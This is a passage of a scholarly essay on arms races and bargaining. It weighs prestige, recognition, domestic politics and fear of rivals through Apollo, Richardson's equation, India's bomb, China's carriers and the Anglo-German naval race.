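Larson and Shevchenko draw their evidence from Chinese and Russian foreign policy after the Cold War. *Prestige Matters*, their policy brief for *International Security*, concludes that both countries are more likely to contribute to global governance when they believe it will raise their prestige. This finding concerns diplomacy, and a state that gains prestige through diplomacy may still continue its arms buildup. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that existing theories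 of status cannot explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China, and proposes that rising and declining states differ in how much they will risk for status. An offer that satisfies a rising state might therefore fail with a declining one.

### Whether recognition can replace ships

The political scientist Michelle Murray set out a theory of recognition in a 2010 article and a later book. She argues that a state becomes a great power only if other states treat it as one. A rising state that is unsure of such treatment turns to something it can control, such as building the battleships that great powers have. The established powers then see the ships as a threat and withhold recognition, which gives the rising state another reason to build. *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (Spoolstra 2020) summarises her hypothesis that a power shift is more likely to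 be peaceful if the established powers recognise the newcomer.

Her main case is Germany before 1914, when German leaders often talked of becoming a world power. But Britain refused Germany recognition, so the case cannot show what would have happened if Britain had granted it. Germany also had strategic reasons for a fleet, and the domestic coalition Snyder describes wanted ships as well.

For comparison, Britain made a considerable concession to a rising United States in the same years. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America and let the Americans build and control one alone. The two countries stayed at peace, and British recognition may have made the American fleet less alarming, but the United States went on building battleships.

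Something similar happened in 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles that named equality as a basis for relations between their countries, which Soviet leaders had long wanted. But the growth in Soviet warheads that Miller describes continued through the 1970s. The Soviet Union had also gained this recognition only after it built enough missiles to rival the American force, so other governments could reasonably conclude that weapons were the way to get it.

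Neither case is a clean test, because neither Britain in 1901 nor the United States in 1972 offered recognition in place of the weapons. But the cases give little support to the hopeful entry in the table, because neither includes a government that accepted recognition and built less. Recognition may still help two governments live with each other's arms.

### Apollo as a contest for first place

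In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, Musgrave and Nexon compare the American Moon landings with the huge fleets that a Ming emperor began sending around the Indian Ocean in 1405. They argue that both governments paid for an expensive display because events had cast doubt on their claim to lead. The emperor had taken the throne from his nephew and wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him. President Kennedy faced a Soviet Union that had launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space in April 1961.

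An American government survey that October found that 78 percent of people in Britain thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space, while 7 percent thought the United States was. In France the figures were 80 and 2 percent. Kennedy had asked his advisers for a goal that would convincingly show American superiority, and NASA told him that only a crewed moon landing offered a sure chance of beating the Soviets. The Apollo programme eventually cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project.

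Musgrave and Nexon have good evidence that prestige was the main reason for Apollo. In May 1961 NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, advised that the United States was behind only in feats that brought prestige, not in the scientific, commercial or military uses of space. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviets could justify spending so much so fast. He may have exaggerated, since he was arguing with Webb about priorities, but he was speaking in private. The military explanation is also weak, because Apollo needed far more powerful rockets than any missile did.

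The prestige came from being first to the Moon, so support for the programme should fall if the rival drops out. Something like that happened in 1963. Bernard Lovell, a British astronomer, returned from a tour of Soviet observatories and reported that the Soviets had put off landing a crew because robots would be cheaper and safer. Kennedy told reporters that the United States should carry on anyway, because a Moon flight would show that it could dominate space. But Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a history of later joint missions, blames the rumour for substantial cuts to NASA's budget, which the administration could not reverse. Apollo was therefore at least partly rival-driven, even though it was not a weapon and nobody feared it.

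### Kennedy's offer to go together

Two countries racing to the Moon could share first place by landing together. Kennedy raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

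Kennedy tried again in public on 20 September 1963, in a speech to the United Nations. Two days earlier his adviser McGeorge Bundy had written that if the United States competed, it should make every effort to land before 1970, but if it cooperated, "the pressure comes off". *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, in The Space Review, recounts that Arthur Schlesinger, who drafted the proposal, thought it would save both countries a good deal of money. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that the Soviet foreign minister called the speech "very good". The Soviet government made no official comment.

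The offer immediately met opposition at home. Olin Teague, a Texan who chaired the House subcommittee on crewed flight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy was abandoning the goal, and told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. The House subcommittee that controlled NASA's money came within one vote of cutting the agency's $5.7 billion request to $4.2 billion. Congress had funded Apollo to beat the Soviets, so Kennedy's offer to share the victory weakened the case for the program. In December Congress forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without its consent. Even if Khrushchev had accepted, the president might not have been able to carry out the offer.

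Less is known about the Soviet side. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote that his father was generally receptive, but that the Soviets stopped seriously considering the idea after Kennedy's assassination that November. The Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of long-range missiles, opposed it. A son's memoir is thin evidence, and some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society. The Soviet government also had little to trade in September 1963. It could not offer to give up a crewed landing programme, because it did not approve one until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced Apollo. Working closely with NASA would also have shown the Americans how far behind it was.

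President Johnson renewed the offer in December. In January 1964 NASA sent him its proposals, which began with swapping data from past flights and moved on to robotic missions to help prepare for a landing. NASA advised against any project that would make the United States depend on Soviet performance. Papers filed with Bundy's *Memorandum for the President* (1964) show that Moscow had not replied by the end of April.

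NASA's condition was prudent, but the United States would have kept its entire programme under it. The two countries would have shared some of the credit without either building less. Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, also argued in 1964 that combining American and Soviet hardware would cost more in the long run and delay the landing well into the 1970s. If he was right, the joint mission would not have produced the savings that make arms limits attractive.

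The United States and the Soviet Union flew a joint mission in July 1975, when an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit and the crews shook hands. By then the United States had won the race to the Moon and stopped going there, and the American crew flew in a spacecraft left over from the lunar programme.

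## How to tell a domestic motive from fear of a rival

Historians know why Kennedy wanted to reach the Moon partly because he taped his meetings. Few weapons programmes leave such good evidence of motive, so scholars who agree on how many ships a state built, and when, can still disagree about whether it acted from fear or for domestic reasons, and therefore about whether its rival could have bargained for fewer.

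Public statements don't show whether a government is arming out of fear or for domestic reasons, because a government that wants money for weapons will name a rival either way. After India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about a "deteriorating security environment" and a nuclear-armed China, according to South Asian Voices. His party had come to power only months earlier, on a manifesto that mentioned acquiring nuclear weapons. Vajpayee would have written much the same letter whether he had acted from fear or for votes, because Clinton was unlikely to excuse the tests for being popular in India.

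Evidence of lobbying is not decisive either, because shipbuilders who campaign for a bigger fleet are most likely to succeed when a neighbour is building one. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) objects to studies that start with a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Inferring a domestic motive from the presence of contractors would be the same mistake, since every large programme has them.

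### Richardson's equation

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson gave the problem a mathematical form in 1919. In his model, a state's arms change each year according to

change in x = ky − ax + g

where x is the state's own arms and y is its rival's. The number k measures how strongly the state reacts to the rival. The number a measures how much its existing arms hold it back, through their cost and the public's resistance to paying for them. The constant g covers every reason for arming that does not vary with the rival's arms. The state stops adding or cutting arms when ky + g equals ax, so its arms settle at (ky + g)/a.

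Suppose that a is 1 for every state, both here and in the table. A fearful state with a k of 0.5 and a g of 10 will spend 60 on arms if its rival spends 100. A purely domestic builder with a k of 0 and a g of 60 will also spend 60. If the rival then cuts its spending to 60, the fearful state's spending falls to 40 and the domestic builder's stays at 60. The table adds a state with mixed motives.

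| Rival's spending | Fearful state (k = 0.5, g = 10) | Mixed motives (k = 0.25, g = 35) | Domestic builder (k = 0, g = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

An observer could tell these states apart only if the rival's spending changed from 100. Even then, a state that does not react may have no domestic motive, because g also includes old grievances and fear of other enemies.

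A state may also respond differently to a rise in its rival's arms than to a cut. Suppose that shipbuilders use the rival's growth from 60 to 100 to get their own navy's budget raised from 40 to 60, then keep it at 60 when the rival cuts back. A researcher with figures only for the years of growth would estimate k at 0.5 and wrongly predict that a cut by the rival would bring a cut in return. *Econometrics and Arms Races* (Rattinger 1976) uses asymmetric responses as an example of what statistical work could add to arms race models. The problem is serious for research on bargaining because arms races provide plenty of data on increases but very little on cuts.

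Fearon's more basic complaint is that Richardson's states react automatically and never choose. In the worked example, State A gains 2 by building even if State B holds back. So if B scrapped its ships without asking for anything in return, A would keep building, just as if its k were zero. Yet A would accept a mutual limit, which is worth 4 to it. A unilateral cut can make a fearful state look like a domestic builder, so a better test is a conditional offer, in which B promises to cut only if A does and to rebuild if A cheats. A state that turns down such an offer, even though it could check that B was complying, probably has some reason to build other than fear.

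### What the spending figures can show

During the Cold War, researchers tried to estimate k from American and Soviet military budgets. *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977), a RAND Corporation report, re-examined a model in which the United States, the Soviet Union and China each adjusted its defence budget in response to the other two. The report compared two statistical techniques on the same data, one that estimated each country's equation separately and one that allowed for all three budgets influencing one another at once. Neither produced estimates useful for choosing an American strategy, and the report concluded that the model might not describe the world very well.

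Other researchers did find patterns, but not always the same ones. In 1979 Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack linked American military spending to elections and to the government's wish to stimulate the economy, which would suggest a large g. Most tests for a reaction between rivals checked whether one side's spending rose a year or so after the other's. John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that these tests measured the wrong thing. Two well-informed governments would anticipate each other and adjust before the rival's increase appeared in any budget. The absence of a delayed reaction is therefore poor evidence that the superpowers ignored each other.

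The Soviet figures were also unreliable. Researchers distrusted the defence budget that the Soviet Union published, so they relied on estimates by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, mainly because it had misjudged what Soviet weapons cost to make. Its count of the weapons changed much less. Random errors in the rival's figures make a state seem less responsive than it is. If errors account for half the variation in the figures, a simple regression will on average estimate k as 0.25 when the true value is 0.5.

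But officials in Washington could only react to what they believed at the time, so the CIA's old estimates are the right ones to use for the American side of the race, even though they were wrong. A researcher who replaces them with more accurate figures may understate the American reaction.

Inertia also makes the two motives harder to tell apart, because most of this year's military budget pays for soldiers already in uniform and ships already half built. If the fearful state in the table closed only a fifth of the gap between its current and desired spending each year, its spending would fall after the rival's cut from 60 to 56, then to 52.8, then to about 50. In the first year or two, a 10 percent error in the figures could hide most of the difference between this state and the domestic builder.

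Researchers usually include last year's spending among their predictors, which can bias the results. Rattinger shows that if unexplained shocks tend to persist from year to year, the estimate of inertia will be wrong no matter how much data the researcher has. In his simplest case the estimate approaches (b + r)/(1 + br), where b is the true inertia and r is the persistence of the shocks. If b is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the researcher will find an inertia of about 0.7, and so will attribute to last year's budget changes that the rival may have caused.

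Arms races are also short. Rattinger notes that with six years of data and four explanatory variables, an equation has to account for more than 99 percent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant. Researchers who add domestic variables to make their models more realistic therefore soon have too few years of data to test them.

The end of the Cold War was a much larger change than any in the budget studies. American military spending fell by roughly a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, which suggests that k was well above zero. But Congress had started cutting before the Berlin Wall fell, because it was worried about the federal deficit. The remaining two thirds doesn't measure domestic motives either, since the United States still had troops in South Korea and the Persian Gulf.

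The RAND report recommended studying particular areas of military competition instead of whole budgets. That seems right, since a total that includes both pensions and submarines can hide a strong reaction to a rival in one type of weapon.

### Whether the danger alone would justify the buildup

Glaser tests whether arming is the best way to protect the state. This test works even if the rival changes nothing. If a planner with no stake in the shipbuilding contracts would order 40 ships and the government orders 60, the state's security environment explains 40 of them, and the other 20 need another explanation.

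The comparison also shows how much the extra ships matter. Glaser argues that arming is a state's best policy when its environment requires a buildup, even if arming provokes a war. An unneeded buildup and the race that follows reduce the state's own security, and these suboptimal races are the ones that make war needlessly likely.

A government can pass the test by coincidence if it orders 40 ships to please the port towns and the planner would also have recommended 40. This matters for bargaining because, if the neighbour then scrapped its fleet, the planner would recommend fewer ships but the government would still order 40. The planner's figure is also open to dispute because it depends on how likely the planner thinks an attack is. A historian who thinks Britain threatened Germany before 1914 will find less excess in Tirpitz's fleet than one who does not.

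### Three explanations of India's bomb

Sagan gives three explanations for why states seek nuclear weapons. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to counter a foreign threat, especially a nuclear one. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests, and they use foreign threats as opportunities to promote it. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb because they believe a modern great power should have one, much as poor countries set up unprofitable national airlines.

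Advocates of all three models can cite India as evidence. India lost a border war to China in 1962, China tested a bomb in 1964, and India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974. These events fit the security model, but Sagan thinks it is hard to explain the ten-year gap between the explosions if India was acting out of fear. American intelligence agencies had estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon within four or five years. Yet after the Chinese test, India began no crash programme and made no consistent effort to get a nuclear power to protect it.

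A long argument inside the government followed. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal but allowed preparations for a peaceful explosion. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped those preparations. After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted a test began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

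Gandhi made the decision with a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister two days before. Recession and riots had by then reduced support for Gandhi's government to an all-time low. The Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that her support rose by a third in the month after the test. She later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she granted that the test "would have been useful for elections".

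Sagan accepts that none of this proves a domestic motive. The polls are weak evidence, because a prime minister who feared China would have seen the same rise in popularity, and the institute attributed the rise partly to her crackdown on a railway strike. The exclusion of the armed services is stronger evidence, because a government that intended to deter China would eventually have needed their plans, although it might have left them out at first to keep the secret.

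Some evidence also supports the norms model. Nine in ten Indians who had heard of the 1974 test told pollsters they were personally proud of it. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Vajpayee, complained of "nuclear apartheid", meaning rules that let five countries keep the bomb and denied it to the rest. *Why Do States Build*, a paper from the US Air Force's staff college, uses India to argue that all three pressures can act at once.

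If they do, an outsider who wants India to hold back has to address more than one of them.

| Model | Why India tested in 1974 | What might have persuaded it not to |
|---|---|---|
| Security | China had the bomb and had recently beaten India in a war | A nuclear power's protection, or Chinese restraint |
| Domestic politics | Scientists wanted the project and Gandhi wanted support | Other work and prestige for the laboratories |
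| Norms | The bomb was a mark of a great power | Another mark of rank, such as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council |

An offer that suits one model can do harm under another. Sagan points out that an American promise to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally may make that ally feel safe enough not to build its own. But the promise also shows other countries that great powers rely on nuclear weapons, which makes the bomb more attractive as a symbol.

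### Timing and comparison as evidence

When the rival's arms have not changed, historians can sometimes use the order of events to tell the motive. President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa had built its six bombs because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. But Sagan notes that research on nuclear explosives began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and that the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. This is good evidence that the programme did not begin as a response to Cuban troops.

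The order of events is weaker evidence of motive at the end of the programme. In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs. Sagan suspects that de Klerk did not want a future black government to inherit them. But the threat from outside was already shrinking, since the agreement that gave Namibia its independence dated from 1988 and a ceasefire had been negotiated in Angola. Both explanations predict the same decision at almost the same time.

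Historians can also compare states that faced the same danger. French leaders began a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 1954, and many writers explain it by Soviet power and doubts about American protection. Sagan argues that West Germany, Italy, Belgium and Norway had similar reasons to worry but built no nuclear weapons, and he thinks the French wanted the bomb mainly to remain a great power. The comparison is useful but isn't entirely fair, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons and smaller countries could afford less.

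Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 come closest to isolating the effect of a rival's actions. Pakistan had probably been able to test a bomb for years but had not done so. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Little else could have changed Pakistan's policy so quickly. The public loudly demanded that the government reply, but those demands were a response to India's tests, so they do not count as a domestic motive as defined here.

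This supports part of the argument in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a reply to Sagan which argues that security concerns influence domestic politics and norms. If that is generally true, a rival can weaken the pro-bomb lobby by becoming less threatening. The argument is harder to apply to South Africa's early research, which the mining and nuclear industries promoted before the threat de Klerk described had appeared.

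### China's aircraft carriers

In 1998 China bought an unfinished Soviet aircraft carrier, the *Varyag*, from Ukraine, and in August 2011 the refitted ship went to sea. Ross (2009), in *China's Naval Nationalism*, had already argued that nationalism, social unrest and the leaders' concern for their legitimacy were behind China's naval ambitions. He used a benchmark much like Glaser's. Because China is a land power with long borders to defend, he thought its best naval strategy was to keep enemy ships away from its coast, and submarines and missiles are more useful for that than carriers.

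Ross developed the case in a 2011 policy brief, the Belfer Center's *China's Aircraft Carrier*. He disputed the view of many observers that China wanted carriers to protect its oil shipments. Imported oil, he wrote, supplied less than 9 percent of China's energy, while domestic coal supplied 70 percent, and the government could ration petrol in a war. He compared the carrier to the 2008 Olympics and high-speed railways, other grand projects the Communist Party had used to try to win over a nationalist public. The oil figure understates China's dependence on imports, since lorries, warplanes and tanks cannot run on coal.

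Ross also thought that the carriers made the United States safer, because they took money from China's submarine force and would need submarines to escort them. If he was right, the United States had no reason to offer China anything in return for a limit. In the worked example, a state loses 6 when its rival outbuilds it, but on Ross's account the American loss was zero or less. He still predicted that China's naval nationalism would lead the United States to spend more on its own navy and would make policy towards China more partisan.

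Michael Glosny and Phillip Saunders, in an exchange with Ross, *Debating China's Naval Nationalism* (Glosny, Saunders and Ross, 2010), called his explanation, naval nationalism, an "underdeveloped and unconvincing" account of why China wanted a navy that could operate far from home. They argued that China's threat environment had changed and that its deeper involvement in the world economy had given it more interests overseas. They also accused Ross of arbitrarily narrowing China's interests and the strategies open to it, which made carriers look like a worse choice than they were. They and Ross disagree largely about the benchmark for judging carriers.

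China has since put three carriers into service: the *Varyag*, renamed the *Liaoning*, in 2012, a second in 2019, and the much larger *Fujian* in November 2025. Ross had thought China might have to buy Russian aircraft for its carriers, but it built its own. It also added dozens of modern destroyers. Ross had thought the army's needs would hold the navy back, but in 2015 China announced a cut of 300,000 troops, most of them from the army.

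China has built three carriers, along with escorts and supply ships, which fits Glosny and Saunders's explanation better than Ross's. A government that wanted only a symbol could have stopped after one or two carriers and not spent money on the other ships. But Glosny and Saunders were explaining a limited ability to operate far from home, and China's fleet can now do more than that. Ross could also answer that a public that wants first-rank status will not be satisfied with three carriers while the United States has eleven.

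Growth by itself is also weak evidence of motive, as Richardson's equation shows. As China became richer, any given fleet became less of a burden, so the coefficient a fell. If a falls from 1 to 0.5 while the rival's spending stays at 100, spending by both the fearful state and the domestic builder in the table rises from 60 to 120. The United States kept ten or eleven carriers throughout these years, so China's fleet did not simply follow the number of American carriers. China may have been responding to American submarines, bases and alliances, or to what it could now afford.

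Even if Ross was wrong, a bargain might not be possible, because some of the overseas interests in Glosny and Saunders's explanation have little to do with the United States. A navy that protects merchant ships from pirates off Somalia, or evacuates Chinese workers from a civil war, would need ships for those missions even if the American fleet stayed in port. An American offer to build fewer carriers could reduce only the part of China's programme that responds to American power, and neither government has made the kind of conditional offer that would show how large that part is.

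## Naval limits that failed and naval limits that held, 1898–1936

Earlier naval rivals made each other conditional offers. Britain and Germany discussed limits before 1914 but agreed on none. Argentina and Chile signed a naval treaty in 1902 and carried it out. A few years later Brazil started a battleship race with both, which went on until money ran short and war broke out in Europe. In 1922 five powers accepted ratios for their largest warships, which lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan's withdrawal took effect.

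### What the German fleet was for

Between 1898 and 1912 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed five fleet laws. The first provided for 19 battleships, and the second doubled that to 38 in 1900. By 1912 the planned total was 61 capital ships (battleships and the large cruisers that fought alongside them). The laws also fixed how long each ship would serve. If each of the 61 ships served twenty years, German yards would have to build about three replacements a year indefinitely, regardless of what Britain built or who won German elections.

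Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office from 1897, wanted a steady building rate. *Obstacles, Success, and Risks* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes a survey of naval policy he wrote in November 1905. His first aim was a guaranteed three large ships a year, which he meant to get by reducing the Reichstag's control over the naval budget. The fleet's chief purpose was to remove the threat from England. Such a programme resembles that of the domestic builder in Richardson's equation, who ignores the rival, but it would also suit a strategist who needed twenty undisturbed years.

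Tirpitz did not expect to beat the Royal Navy, but his "risk theory" was that a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's could do enough damage in losing to leave Britain vulnerable to other navies. Suppose Britain has 60 battleships, Germany has 40, and France and Russia have 45 between them. If Britain loses 20 ships defeating Germany, it has 40 left, fewer than the French and Russians. Britain would therefore avoid a war and, Tirpitz hoped, make concessions to Germany overseas. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) describes the fleet as a way to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal global empire.

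Tirpitz's theory worked only if Britain had other enemies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and between those settlements Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. In the example, this removes the 45 hostile ships, so Britain can safely lose 20 of its own. Yet in 1908 Tirpitz got the Reichstag to speed up construction to four ships a year.

Some historians explain this persistence by domestic politics. In 1930 Eckart Kehr argued that the fleet laws resulted from a deal between heavy industry and the big landowners, who both wanted to keep the Social Democrats, the workers' party, out of power. Snyder later used this deal as an example of vote-trading. Volker Berghahn extended the argument in *Der Tirpitz-Plan* (1971), claiming that the fleet was meant to rally the middle classes and some of the workers behind the monarchy, and that a self-renewing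 navy law protected the Kaiser's ships from a parliament that might one day turn against him.

Tirpitz did call naval expansion a "palliative" against the Social Democrats, and he argued for the 1912 law partly by saying it would unite the conservative and middle-class parties. Berghahn's critics can reply that a minister who needs conservative votes will naturally tell conservatives that a larger navy would help their cause. Rolf Hobson, in *Imperialism at Sea* (2002), instead emphasizes naval strategists and the ideology of sea power fashionable at the time. Bönker also treats the wish for world power as the main cause, though he thinks industry, the press and nationalist politics made the buildup harder to give up.

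The empire's finances are a problem for the domestic explanation. Seligmann and Epkenhans put its debt at about 2.3 billion marks in 1900 and 4.8 billion in 1910. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to raise money with an inheritance tax, the landowners fought it, even though Kehr describes them as partners in the fleet. Snyder would expect coalition members to leave the bill to others, but the fleet was now dividing the parties it was meant to unite. In January 1912 the Social Democrats became the largest party in the Reichstag. By then the fleet had disappointed both the strategic and the domestic hopes for it, so its continued growth does not show which had mattered more.

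Britain's motive is clearer. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed to start only one battleship and one armoured cruiser the following year. After the German law of 1908 it asked for at least six battleships, and the government eventually ordered eight. Part of Britain's alarm had a domestic cause in Germany. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract on a ship due in 1909 to avoid laying off workers, and the British naval attaché reported that Germany was building an extra battleship.

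### The Haldane mission

In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to see whether the two governments could make a trade. John Röhl's *Doomed to failure* (2014) credits the initiative to two businessmen, the Hamburg shipping director Albert Ballin and the financier Sir Ernest Cassel. Tirpitz was preparing the last of the five laws. It would add three battleships over five years, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, and keep more of the fleet manned and ready in peacetime.

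Britain wanted Germany to drop the new law or at least slow it down, and in return could offer help in acquiring African colonies and a promise not to attack. Germany wanted a promise of neutrality. According to *German Diplomacy*, a wartime press report of the German government's version, Germany first proposed that if either country went to war, the other would observe at least a benevolent neutrality and try to keep the conflict local. Britain answered that it would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and pursue no aggressive policy. The final German text asked for neutrality only if war was "forced upon" Germany. Dominion's *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915) says Sir Edward Grey refused because he feared for Britain's friendships with other powers. The German government published its version when it wanted to look reasonable, but the disagreement it describes was real.

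Grey had good reason to refuse. Almost any government can claim that war was forced upon it, and a neutral Britain might have had to watch Germany defeat France. Britain also had little to gain from a limit, because it was already winning the race. John H. Maurer (2014), not the Maurer who wrote about the ABM treaty, counts 29 British capital ships launched between 1908 and 1912 against 17 German ones. A limit would have saved Britain money, but neutrality might have cost it the balance of power in Europe, so the bargaining range was probably empty, whatever German shipyards wanted.

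Tirpitz offered to start the three extra ships later but not to give them up. When the Admiralty studied the draft law that Haldane brought home, it worried more about the crews than the ships, because a fully crewed fleet could strike at short notice. On 9 February, while Haldane was still in Berlin, Winston Churchill, the new First Lord of the Admiralty, said in a speech in Glasgow that British naval power was essentially defensive (text held by the Churchill Archives Centre). His description of the German navy as something of a luxury caused great offence in Germany.

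Germany's demand for British neutrality in return for naval limits looks strategic, since neutrality would not bring orders to German shipyards. A government that was building only for domestic reasons could have asked for something to show its voters, or for the recognition as an equal that Murray thinks Germany wanted. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hoped for colonies, and in January 1912 he told the Kaiser that an agreement would bring Germany a great colonial empire and split Britain from France and Russia.

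But the demand for neutrality is good evidence mainly of Bethmann's motive. He was worried about a war on land and, in Maurer's account, saw battleships as something to trade. Tirpitz thought the British approach was a trick to wreck his programme. He would accept only a ratio that gave the German fleet a chance in battle, and only together with a political agreement in Germany's favour. An official who wanted no deal could have made the same demand as one who badly wanted neutrality, so it is poor evidence of Tirpitz's motive.

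Tirpitz's motive mattered more because, as Bönker finds, he could veto any agreement. His veto depended on the Kaiser, who usually took his side. The American Joint Chiefs had similar power over presidents in Miller's cases, but they let treaties through in return for new weapons. It is hard to think of compensation that would have satisfied Tirpitz, since the fleet was his life's work, and Maurer thinks he would have resigned rather than agree to a pause. In terms of the compensation range, some offer might have been enough for Germany even if Tirpitz would have rejected it.

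### Churchill's naval holiday

On 18 March 1912 Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "holiday" from building battleships. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. If Germany built extra ships, Britain would build two for each of them. The Spectator (1913) reported that Britain planned 25 ships over the next six years to Germany's 14, and would still build two for each extra German ship. Churchill repeated the offer in March 1913 and again that October, when he proposed that Britain put off four ships and Germany two. By his figures, Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

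The Kaiser replied in 1912 that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In 1913 Bethmann told the Reichstag that he was waiting for formal proposals, while German diplomats privately asked the British to stop mentioning the subject. Churchill gave the Germans an excuse by leaving the details vague. When a member of parliament asked him that August about difficulties raised in a semi-official German publication, Churchill had nothing to add (Hansard, 1913).

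German naval officers also objected to the terms. The Spectator (1913) noted that the October offer left out ships that Canada might pay for and any that Britain might need in the Mediterranean. A press report from Berlin, *A Naval Holiday*, said that well-informed naval circles thought the plan even more one-sided than the 1912 offer, and that a ratio of 16 to 10 would collapse if Churchill could leave out the Canadian ships.

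To judge this complaint, suppose the two fleets have 32 and 20 ships, a ratio of 16 to 10, and Canada provides three more for Britain.

| | Britain | Germany | German fleet as a share of the British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build, no Canadian ships | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Both pause, no Canadian ships | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| Both build, three Canadian ships | 39 | 22 | 56% |
| Both pause, three Canadian ships | 35 | 20 | 57% |

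The Canadian ships would have hurt Germany's position with or without the pause, and Germany would still have been slightly better off with it. Germany could fairly have asked for better terms because of the exceptions, but they were a poor reason to prefer building.

Jobs were another concern. A cable in the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reported claims in the Berlin press that Churchill only wanted time for British yards to catch up on late orders, and that a pause would close German yards that were already short of work. Maurer says that Tirpitz worried about unemployment and unrest too, but also feared that the offer would be popular. In 1912 the treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, had resigned rather than accept higher naval spending, and in the spring of 1913 Tirpitz complained that the Reichstag had become less hostile to a pause. For many people in Germany, the domestic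 benefit of building was small or negative, but they did not control the decision.

Britain had offered to stop building if Germany did, and each side could see the other's battleships under construction, though attachés sometimes misread what they saw. A government building only out of fear of Britain should have been interested. Germany's refusal suggests another motive, though not necessarily a domestic one, because a country that still hoped to reach two thirds of the British fleet would also reject a pause at a lower ratio. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) uses the German programme as an example of a buildup so strongly motivated that an offer of equal restraint could not stop it.

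Churchill also had domestic reasons for making the offer. Many Liberals hated the cost of the race, and the offer reassured them that he had tried to end it. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence, thought he was "playing to the radical gallery". Bönker regards the holiday proposals as pure propaganda, while Maurer, writing in a magazine about Churchill, thinks he meant them. They can both be partly right, since Churchill needed the offer for his party but would also have gained if Germany had accepted it. Britain would have saved money and kept its lead.

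### What the army did to the race

The German navy lost priority to the army without any agreement with Britain. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) notes that the army's expansion in 1912 came largely at the navy's expense. British scholars have usually seen this as a sign that Germany knew it could not win at sea. The General Staff simply thought the fleet wasted men and money, and its war plan included no naval operations.

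Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Decay*, add that money was already short. As soon as the 1912 law had passed, Tirpitz's closest collaborator, Eduard von Capelle, warned him that the cost ruled out any further increase. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz thought that more ships would only help Churchill get more money, although the Kaiser still wanted them. By Bönker's count, Britain had 45 ships finished or under construction when war came, and Germany had 26, four fewer than two thirds of the British total.

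A growing threat from Russia and France therefore did more to slow German shipbuilding than anything Britain offered. This counts against the idea that the fleet served only domestic interests, since shipbuilders and naval enthusiasts would have kept wanting ships whatever Russia did. Domestic interests could still have been part of the reason for the fleet, because a firm like Krupp, which made armour for the navy, could also sell guns to the army. Germany got nothing from Britain for slowing down, though two years earlier it might have traded some of the same restraint for colonies if Tirpitz had allowed it.

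### Argentina and Chile, 1902

Argentina and Chile began buying warships in the late 1880s because they disagreed about their border in the Andes and Patagonia. Each new ship was usually slightly better than the rival's last one, as we would expect if each country was responding to the other. Neither country could build a large warship, so both ordered them in Europe, and a limit would not have taken work from Argentine or Chilean shipyards.

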